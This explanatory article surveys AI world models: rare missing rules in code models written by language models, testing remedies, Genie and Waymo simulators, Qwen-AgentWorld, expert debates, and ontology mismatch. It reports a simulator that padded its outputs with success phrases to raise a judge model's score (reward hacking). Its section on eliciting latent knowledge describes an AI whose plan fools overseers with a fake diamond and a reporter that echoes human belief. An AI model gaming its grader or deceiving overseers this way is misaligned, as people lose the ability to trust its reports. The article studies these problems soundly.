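The generalized chess game that Lehrach and colleagues invented worked better, because competent players often maneuver for a long time while random players usually blunder into an early finish. Normally, a game that reaches 100 moves, counting both sides, is a draw. Aguilar Martín added a rule that gives the win to the player with more pieces. It decided 2.5 percent of 3,000 random games. Between competent players, 28 percent of games lasted 100 moves in one measurement and 43 percent in another. (The paper also claims that the rule decides about half of competent games, which is hard to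 reconcile with those figures.)

In the main experiment, two planners played each other under the true rules, each running 600 simulations per move. In half of the 4,800 games, one planner used a model that lacked the added rule. A draw counted as half a win.

| Model used by the planner | Games | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 2,400 | 0.495 | 0.475–0.515 |
| Added rule missing | 2,400 | 0.404 | 0.384–0.424 |

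The difference of 0.091 is the *play cost* of the missing rule. A planner without the rule predicts a draw at move 100, so when it is a piece behind, it has no reason to take risks before then.

The same incomplete model was at least 98 percent accurate on the states its planner visited. It is wrong only about the final position of a game that reaches move 100, so in the competent games from the 43 percent measurement, it can be wrong about at most 0.43 positions per game on average. Those games averaged 52 moves, which puts the error rate at no more than about 0.8 percent. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem in environments where little changes from one step to the next, so a prediction that merely copies the old state can look accurate.

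Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete model in the main experiment by hand, to isolate the effect of one rule. A second experiment used programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the incomplete rules and 40 random games. In ten of 20 attempts, the added rule decided at least one of the sample games, and none of those programs passed. Nine of the other ten passed, but they won only 0.345 of their games, compared with 0.499 for the true rules. This shortfall of 0.154 is larger than the hand-written model's, perhaps because the programs had other faults too.

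### How harm depends on rarity and the number of test games

Suppose a random game reveals the missing rule with probability $r$, which Aguilar Martín calls its *rarity*. One game fails to reveal it with probability $1-r$, so $N$ independent games all fail to reveal it with probability $(1-r)^N$. If the flawed model passes only in that case, then

$$\text{expected harm}=\text{play cost}\times(1-r)^N$$

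With the measured play cost of 0.091, the expected loss in win rate is as follows.

| Rarity | 20 test games | 100 test games | 1,000 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.055 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.033 |

Testing on a hundred games removes most of the harm from the more common rule but little of the harm from the rarer one. A tester needs about $3/r$ random games for a 95 percent chance of revealing a rule, which is roughly 120 games for the first row and 3,000 for the second. The five sample games that Lehrach and colleagues used would have an 88 percent chance of missing a rule that comes up in 2.5 percent of games, although their language model also had the complete written rules.

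The probability of missing the rule can be calculated exactly if the games are independent, but the loss in performance, which depends on the planner, the opponent and the environment, has to be measured. Aguilar Martín proves that this loss can't exceed the probability that the planner uses a wrong part of the model during a game, because until then the planner plays exactly as it would with the true model.

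Such an error can do far more damage than it did in the chess game. A follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), used a simulated cart with a small reward on its left and a large one on its right, behind a wall. With the wall in one position, only 1.1 percent of random runs touched it, so a set of 40 runs had a 63 percent chance of missing it entirely. A planner whose model lacked the wall drove into it on every run and kept trying to go through. Its average reward was 0.02, while a planner with the true model averaged 17.8.

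The formula also assumes that the language model learns any rule that appears in its sample. When it doesn't, the program should fail the check, but it may pass if a developer keeps retesting it on new games until a batch happens to lack the rule. In one set of runs, each new batch of 120 games had a 4.6 percent chance of lacking the rule, so the chance of at least one such batch in seven was 28 percent. Six of the 20 programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote passed this way.

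Testing the finished program once on a separate sample is safer. According to the follow-up, if a program can lack a rule only because the rule never came up in the training sample, the chance of missing it falls exponentially with the combined size of the two samples. Adding 40 separate test games to 40 training games lowers the chance of missing a rule that comes up in 2.5 percent of games from 36 to 13 percent.

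The formula covers one missing rule at a time, and the developer has to know how rare that rule is. A developer who doesn't know the rule exists can't look that up.

### Learning a missing rule from examples

If the rule is missing because the sample was too small, the obvious fix is to add examples of it. Aguilar Martín tried this with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, starting from the incomplete written rules.

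| Additional information | Model | Moves predicted correctly in the check | Rule in the program | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | mini | 100% | no | 0.28 |
| 54 examples from real games | mini | 95.9% | no | 0.35 |
| 54 examples from real games | full | 95.9% | no | 0.42 |
| 120 examples from artificial positions | mini | 91.6% | no | 0.35 |
| 120 examples from artificial positions | full | 0.4% | no | 0.05 |
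| The rule itself, plus the artificial examples | mini | 100% | yes | 0.53 |

Each win rate comes from one program and 40 games, so differences between individual rows are unreliable. The models consistently wrote the rule correctly when the text stated it and never worked it out from examples, which Aguilar Martín summarizes as translating rules rather than inferring them. In a larger test with up to 200 random games in the first batch, all 120 programs lacked the rule.

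Part of the larger test was unfair to the models. The prompt showed only the first 30 recorded moves, so it never included move 100, and the error messages left out the correct result. Aguilar Martín discovered this and ran 12 more attempts with the correct results in the error messages. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, although the models had fixed every other error in nine of them.

The written rules may have misled the models. In one trial, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatch at move 100 but concluded that calling a draw there "already matched the specification". A model that trusts a text over contrary evidence may still be able to infer the rule.

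The follow-up shows that the July finding doesn't hold in every case. When the samples included contact with the cart's wall, or with a stop that limits a pendulum's swing, GPT-5 models wrote the exact missing rule in 105 of 111 attempts. The written description omitted the obstacle in these cases too, so too much trust in a written description can't fully explain the chess result.

The models failed again when the obstacle was a region of a plane, such as a disc that freezes anything entering it. None of 156 programs described the region correctly, and most substituted a straight boundary. In one version, the evidence was sufficient to find the disc, since a simple circle-fitting calculation could recover it from every sample. The language model failed to find the right kind of rule, but it could fit a number within that rule. When Aguilar Martín supplied the region's shape and location,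 it found the one remaining number in all 20 trials.

Rodionov's results show that agents playing ARC-AGI-3 infer rules from their own actions. Unlike Aguilar Martín's models, these agents have no written rules to trust over the evidence, and they can choose an action to test a theory. Their record of play comes largely from carrying out their own plans, so it covers the situations their planner aims for. They also revise their programs whenever a prediction fails, whereas Aguilar Martín's programs stay fixed once play begins.

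Playing with a flawed model and learning from the results isn't enough by itself. Aguilar Martín tried this over three rounds, adding the true outcomes to the examples each time, and the model still didn't learn the rule. Rodionov's agents used newer models and had much more freedom to run code and investigate. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also intended players to discover the rules, while Aguilar Martín chose a rule that random play would rarely reveal. No one seems to have tried the newer agents on the chess game.

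Learning through play also has a drawback, because a missing rule may have to cause a failure before the agent can correct its model. Losing a game does little harm, but an accident with a real machine may do much more.

### Beacon, a game about hidden information

Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon to show that the part of a model that infers hidden information can also be wrong and still pass its check.

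Each player secretly receives a type, 0 or 1. The players then take eight turns each, choosing between two moves. One move is safe and the other loses immediately. Which one is safe depends on the player's own type and how many turns they have taken. A player who knows the rules always survives, and each safe move reveals that player's type to the opponent. At the end, both players guess the other's type. If only one guesses correctly, that player wins, and otherwise the game is a draw.

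Aguilar Martín wrote a model that correctly infers the opponent's type in every round except the last, where it reverses the answer. Two random players both reach that round with probability $(1/2)^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,000. In a check on 2,000 random games, the model was correct in all 8,156 comparisons. A player using it then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct model. Two players with correct models always draw, so the faulty model lowers the player's score by exactly 0.5, the largest possible loss from an even game.

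Beacon is artificial, and two simple poker games didn't have the same problem. Long betting sequences in poker come from repeated raises, which random players make more often than good ones, so random play covers nearly every situation good players encounter. The danger is greater in games where players need skill to survive long enough to reach new situations.

A check that covers only how the game changes will miss errors about hidden information, however many games it uses. In another test, Aguilar Martín had a language model write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the center square, but the instructions didn't mention that the square was hidden. The program predicted the effect of every move correctly, but it was right about what a player sees only 2 percent of the time.

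### Evidence from other researchers

Both of Aguilar Martín's papers are single-author preprints about small games and simulations, and Aguilar Martín chose the missing rules to produce the effect. No one else seems to have repeated the chess experiment. The work Aguilar Martín criticizes has had more scrutiny, since Lehrach and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

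Independent research supports the claim that planners' searches lead them to a model's errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that use neural world models to search for plans. In one task, the planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. Its success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39 percent after 30, even though the model's predicted results kept improving. The extra search had replaced plans that worked with plans whose results the model overestimated.

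Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. These models were neural networks, which can be slightly wrong almost anywhere, whereas the chess program was wrong about one rule. The results support the general mechanism but not Aguilar Martín's figures.

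*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that a program passes if it runs and never breaks conditions that people have declared, such as a quantity staying above zero. When a small language model wrote the programs, every one passed, but none had all the rules right. This check is weaker than replaying real games, so the failure is less surprising than the one in chess. In three other simulated environments, programs that passed made no errors in any of 24 runs of 20 steps.

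### Better tests and more complete rules

The most direct remedy is to test a model on the kind of play it will have to support. For Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players using the true model. The flawed model then made four errors and failed the check. In the chess game, adding games between competent players lowered the incomplete program's accuracy from 100 to 99.96 percent, so it would still have passed a test with a threshold of 99.9 percent.

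A tester can also search for counterexamples without a skilled player, by exploring the true game and comparing it with the model in each position. In Beacon, a search that prioritized the longest lines of play found the error after 17 positions. This is easy in Beacon because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, and a search that finds no error proves the model correct only if it has covered every reachable position.

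Both kinds of test need the true game, or at least a reliable record of it, to compare the program against. No proof about the program alone can replace that comparison.

The remaining remedy is to complete the specification before the language model writes any code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the full chess rules, and all of them passed the check. They won 47.1% of their games, slightly below even. But this remedy requires someone who already knows the missing rule, and in an unfamiliar environment there may be no one who does.

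## What developers build today and what experts expect

So far, agents have written world models as programs mainly in experiments. The best-known world models that companies announced in 2026 are large neural networks that generate situations in which other AI systems can practice or be tested. Most of what outsiders know about the accuracy of these world models comes from the companies that built them.

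### Google's Genie and Waymo's simulator

Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, generates a scene frame by frame while a user moves through it. It learned how scenes change by training on a very large collection of videos. People supply a starting picture or description and can type in events, such as a change in the weather, but nobody writes rules for how water flows or snow falls. According to *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, the third version generates 24 frames per second and keeps scenes consistent for minutes.

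Google announced the next version, Genie 4, on October 28, 2026, as a preview for selected testers. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, calls it Google's first real-time world model with sound. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives no figures for how well the model predicts real events, but lists faults. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around. A session lasts only a few minutes, and the model still has trouble with several characters acting independently.

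Genie 4 also depends on Google's language models to keep its scenes coherent. In one demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while generating the scene. At least some of the knowledge of what should happen next therefore comes from a language model.

Video also leaves out a lot of important information. In an example from Mint, a robot shopkeeper trained in a generated shop would learn nothing about a broken freezer that is spoiling the fish, because neither the fault nor the smell appears on camera.

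The robotaxi company Waymo uses Genie more narrowly, to test its driving software on simulated events that its fleet has rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Its engineers trained Genie 3 further to make the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). The model simulates what a car's sensors would report, generating both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

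Engineers using the Waymo World Model can set the car's route, arrange the roads and other traffic, or describe the scene in words. They can also use a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the new route differs too much from the original, because no camera recorded the new view. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing views. But whether going ahead would have been safe also depends on what the other driver would have done. The recording doesn't show that, so the engineers must specify it or the model must generate it.

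The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. For ordinary traffic, Waymo could check the simulator by giving it the start of a recorded drive and comparing its predictions with the rest of the recording. Waymo has no such recordings of events its cars have never encountered, such as meeting an elephant, so the simulator is hardest to check in the situations where Waymo needs it most.

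### A language model that imitates software

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two language models to imitate the software that AI agents work with. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including a command line, web search, an Android phone and a desktop computer. An agent enters a command, and the model predicts what the computer would show in response:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\;o_{\le t},\;a_{\le t})$$

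Here $c$ describes the environment, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has seen so far, and $a_{\le t}$ is everything it has done, including the latest command. The model has no disk or files, so if an agent deletes a file early in a session, the model has to infer from the history, many turns later, that the file is gone.

The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, along with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. People set up most of those environments and supplied many of the lists of possible actions. AI agents drafted the instructions for each environment, which include rules for how its state changes. An agent tested each draft on recorded interactions and revised it over ten rounds. People then approved the final versions, the longest of which has about 1,100 lines. These instructions are partly an AI-written description of the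 environment, but they are less exact than a program because a language model applies them.

In the last stage of training, another language model scored the predictions. Qwen-AgentWorld began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The Qwen Team countered this in part by having programs check some of the predictions exactly.

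To measure accuracy, the Qwen Team built a benchmark of 2,170 predictions based on recordings of leading AI agents at work. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and rated it on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency with earlier turns. Predictions had to match computed results and the contents of files created by the agent exactly, while timestamps only had to be plausible. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions.

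| Environment | Larger Qwen model before this training | After | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Command line | 55.3 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Software engineering | 64.4 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Calls to outside tools | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Average of all seven | 54.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point on a benchmark that the Qwen Team designed. Three judge models ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but their agreement isn't enough to show that such a small lead is real. Because GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model, the near-tie suggests that ordinary language models already hold about as much usable information on how software behaves as a specialized simulator does.

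The Qwen Team also used the simulator to train agents. After a smaller Qwen model practiced on simulated office and computer tasks, its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environment instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator seems to matter.

The results for web search are harder to reconcile with that. Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions are worst for search, yet agents that practiced on its simulated search results scored 50.3 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for agents that trained with a live search engine. This is probably because the trainers could control the simulator. For example, they told it to return incomplete results so that agents had to keep looking. They also had it invent fictional worlds, where agents had to search because they couldn't answer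 from memory. Factual errors do little harm there, since all the facts are made up. A simulator can therefore be good for practice without accurately modeling the real environment, although people then have to choose which departures from reality are useful.

Coding agents may also write small simulators during ordinary work and throw them away afterward, as the agents in Rodionov's text variant could. Developers don't seem to have published figures on how often this happens or how accurate the simulators are.

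### LeCun's case against relying on language models

Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta for 12 years, then left in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

LeCun defines a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", in a podcast remark quoted in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026). He doubts that a system without this ability is an agent at all, and many researchers would agree. Quanta Magazine lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec among those who think world models are essential. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this claim for agents that can pursue many long goals. The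 claim that language models can't provide the predictions is more contested.

LeCun's main argument compares the data used to train a large language model with the data a child takes in. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, an article from LeCun's time at Meta, gives the figures. A person would need half a million years to read the model's training text. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours but has taken in a comparable amount of data by sight, or by touch if the child is blind. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

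The comparison shows how much data exists outside text. But it counts raw data, and most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. It also applies less well to the many leading models that now train on images as well as text.

LeCun has also said in a lecture that systems built on language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*. The experiments with language models support a narrower claim. These models can work out the rules of unfamiliar grid games and predict much of what a command line will print, so they have some ability to predict the effects of actions. However, these tasks consist of symbols, unlike physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

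LeCun's own approach, the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, avoids predicting every pixel. He argues that a person who imagines a glass falling off a table doesn't work out where each splinter will land. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (Jiang, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English article, describes V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. During training, the system hides part of a video and predicts a compressed description of the hidden part instead of its pixels.

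Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on models that compress what they observe, has said the biggest unknown is whether they keep the information an agent will need. MuZero's developers could use a game's score to determine which information mattered, but a household robot has no single score. Hafner, whose Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce whole video frames, doubts that a model should compress so much.

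### How much people should build in

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of leaving human knowledge out of AI systems. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* summarizes his "Bitter Lesson" as the claim that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking. The article describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The resulting program lacked anything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words.

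The success of learned weather models supports Sutton's lesson, although those models still start from a physics-based picture of the atmosphere. The lesson is a reason to prefer learned world models to hand-written ones, but not to prefer neural networks to programs that an agent writes from its own experience.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Brodsky that building AIs that develop their own world models is "entirely realistic" but that "we don't yet know how". Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had learned a model of a racing game years earlier, so Domingos presumably had something much broader in mind. Hafner is more confident. According to Jiang, he thinks researchers already have the core method for robots and mainly lack data, computing power and deployment at scale. But he sees one important gap in systems' ability to predict how a situation will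 develop over a long period without simulating every fraction of a second.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this gap is old and serious. He told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that researchers have long known that simple, uniform ones make planning hopeless. People planning a vacation use many models at different levels of detail, from booking a flight down to pressing a key, rather than choosing 800 million muscle movements in advance.

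Russell also points out that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, because people had to form the concepts first. He had seen nothing like that in deep learning. The newer experiments on discovering equations don't fully resolve his objection, since NewtonBench supplies the relevant variables. An agent that infers the rules of an unlabeled grid game has to find some of its own concepts, but they are far simpler than the concept of an electric field.

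Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a related argument in the article that Jiang adapted. He says that people reason with several layers of causes, consider hypothetical situations, model other people's minds and switch between many models to suit the task. He doubts that enlarging today's world models will reproduce these abilities. However, his argument is about matching human thought, and AlphaZero plays better chess than people without thinking as they do.

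Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks compressed models that a system can run as simulations are valuable, but she objects that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. Researchers haven't agreed on what a world model should cover, or shown that a model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. She also thinks AI systems are poor at judging what they know and how uncertain their predictions are. A better world model might not fix that, and an agent that can't tell when its model is unreliable will still use it to plan.

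### Interests and definitions

Several of these experts have a stake in the answer. LeCun's AMI Labs and Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's World Labs have each raised roughly $1 billion, according to Goldman. LeCun was already arguing for world models in a 2022 paper, so the money doesn't explain his view, but it does give him a financial reason to keep it. Hafner is judging a method he helped create. The academics have also built careers on particular approaches. All of these experts are prominent people whom journalists chose to interview, so their opinions don't show how common each view is among researchers.

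The investment reflects investors' hopes, and these models are still expensive to run. Goldman reports that Odyssey, another company in the field, needs an entire Nvidia H200 chip for each user who accesses its Odyssey 2 model through the API. Each chip can cost up to $40,000.

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model," which Li calls one of the "most overloaded" in AI, as AP reports. If a world model is anything that predicts change, AI systems have been learning them for decades. LeCun's definition requires an agent that uses the predictions. Dreamer 4 meets that definition but Genie on its own doesn't, so Jiang describes Genie 3 as a video-game simulator. If a system must also form its own scientific concepts, as Russell's example suggests, Domingos is right that nobody knows how to build one. Domingos and Hafner could agree on every experimental result so far and still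 give different forecasts.

LeCun's claim about language models is easier to test. If he is right, systems that learn mainly from text will keep failing at ordinary housework no matter how large they get.

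## Whether people can understand and predict a system that models the world in its own terms

Russell has not yet seen deep learning form new scientific concepts. If AI systems start to do so, the people who oversee them may not know what a system's model is about.

To predict a planner's next action, an observer needs to know its goal and what outcome it predicts for each action. This is easy for the robot with the engineer's table, because anyone can read the table and work out when pushing the door will be quicker than the detour. A robot with its own network might instead sort doors by a mixture of sound, vibration and time of day that no language has a word for. An observer can run the network to see what camera image it predicts, but may find nothing in it that corresponds to the door being "locked". This is an *ontology mismatch*, in which two models describe the same environment in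 terms of different things.

### Goals that lose their meaning

An agent's goal may refer to things in its model, so if the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has to maintain a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all, so the agent can't work out which states meet its goal.

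De Blanc proposed translating the goal. For each state $s$ in the new model, a translation $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $s'$ in the old one. If $U_0$ is the value that the old goal assigns to a state, the new value is

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

A good translation lets either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action with the old model and translates the answer back, the result should nearly match the new model's prediction. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. A search program adjusts the translation to minimize the remaining differences.

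The agent in the test case believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten attempts matched the four places with the five as follows.

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
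| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal carries over as hoped. A goal of standing in the third place would have carried over less clearly. The fourth place in the new model would get full value and the middle place about half, although nothing in the original goal determines whether the middle place should count.

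De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor example was also easy for the method, because the two corridors have nearly the same structure. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders care about the environment itself, and an agent might manipulate the readings instead.

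### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explores that danger through a thought experiment. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its learned model predicts what a camera in the vault will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for a plan whose video would rate well. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond gone and a fake in its place that looks perfect on video.

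The model predicted that video correctly, so its calculations must have reflected the swap somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. They want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The trainers can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those situations. These reporters are a *direct translator*, which puts the model's information about the diamond into human terms, and a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

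| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The two differ only in the last row, and the trainers can't label that row correctly if the fake has fooled them. If they label it "yes", training will favor the human simulator, which repeats their mistake.

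The difficulty of direct translation depends on how the model represents the world. If the model recorded what was at every point in space, a short program could check each point in the vault for a diamond. But nobody would know which part of the model to check if it used concepts that people lack.

Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the reporters with better training data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the true answers. That would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning people can do, which fails only on tricks that depend on something no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more, but training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model predicts the videos best.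 But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief, so it would be unclear how to use it to answer questions about anything except the video.

Another idea was to favor simpler reporters during training, because a human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. However, the dictionary may grow with the AI's model, and for a large enough model it could become longer than the description of human reasoning.

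These arguments concern what could go wrong, and Christiano and colleagues rejected any proposal that failed in even one plausible case. They thought a tidy mismatch, with people thinking in solid objects and the AI in atoms, was not very likely, and they worried more about messy concepts that have no short explanation. They also couldn't say whether finding the right translation made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up, tries to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts tampering, by looking for something unusual in how the model reached its prediction. This might not require a full translation.

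### The case that concepts converge

The vault problem would be much easier if capable systems tended to arrive at human concepts on their own. John Wentworth, who criticized the good regulator theorem as johnswentworth, has argued that they should. His *natural abstraction* hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far from it. The path of each air molecule in a room doesn't matter to someone next door, but the temperature might. Many kinds of learner should therefore settle on the same summaries, including everyday human concepts. If so, the agent with the quantum model could still have something that works like temperature, even if it has nothing that works like an atom.

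Othello-GPT is mild evidence that people can understand a system that models the world in its own terms. It represented discs as "mine" and "yours", which researchers could translate into black and white once they accounted for whose turn it was.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, their measures of which things are similar match more closely. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

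*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a test of whether two models place the same items close together. For example, researchers could give 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbors in both. If the two lists shared three items on average, the overlap would be 30 percent, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

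One proposed explanation is that both kinds of model learn how often events occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives the measure that Huh and colleagues use for this, called pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose the sticking door is open half the time, the lamp above it is lit half the time, and the door is open while the lamp is lit 40 percent of the time. The result is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47, which is positive because the two coincide more often than the 25 percent expected by chance. A vision model could learn this from photographs and a language model from written descriptions.

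Critics dispute both the measurements and their meaning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better models are more alike only when researchers measure similarity by the overlap of nearest neighbors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that the models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, the results in Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggest that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations expands.

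Another part of the philosophical critique is the *disjunction problem*, which applies directly to the vault. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs for both diamonds and good fakes. It might represent "diamond", or it might represent "diamond or good fake", and correlations alone can't show which. Two networks could match perfectly in which videos they represent as similar while both group fakes with real diamonds. So even strong evidence of convergence wouldn't show that a reporter's "diamond" means what its users mean by the word.

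### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because people have developed their own chess concepts over centuries and programs now play far better than people do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. This is good evidence that the concepts people and programs use in chess converge to some extent.

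Results were more mixed for a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested it for six human concepts, such as control of the center. Their probes reached up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers but typically only 50 to 65 percent by the 15th of 18 layers. They conclude that the deeper layers work in an alien way. A more ordinary explanation is that layers near the output need to keep only what affects the choice of move, so the network may have used the human concepts and then discarded them. The most elaborate of the three types of probe also did worst, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing.

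Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the activations $z$ along which the preferred line scored at least as high throughout:

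$$v\cdot z_t^{\text{preferred}}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{\text{worse}}\quad\text{at every step } t$$

Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few activations. (When a concept consists of avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.)

Each direction was a candidate concept, and the researchers first tested whether another program could learn it. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then checked for novelty by trying to reconstruct each remaining concept from AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games, its own and those of human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's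 games gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of those left, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both tests.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all. They first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles per concept, then studied its solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

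| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't have a standard error below about 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies. The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to expect strange moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

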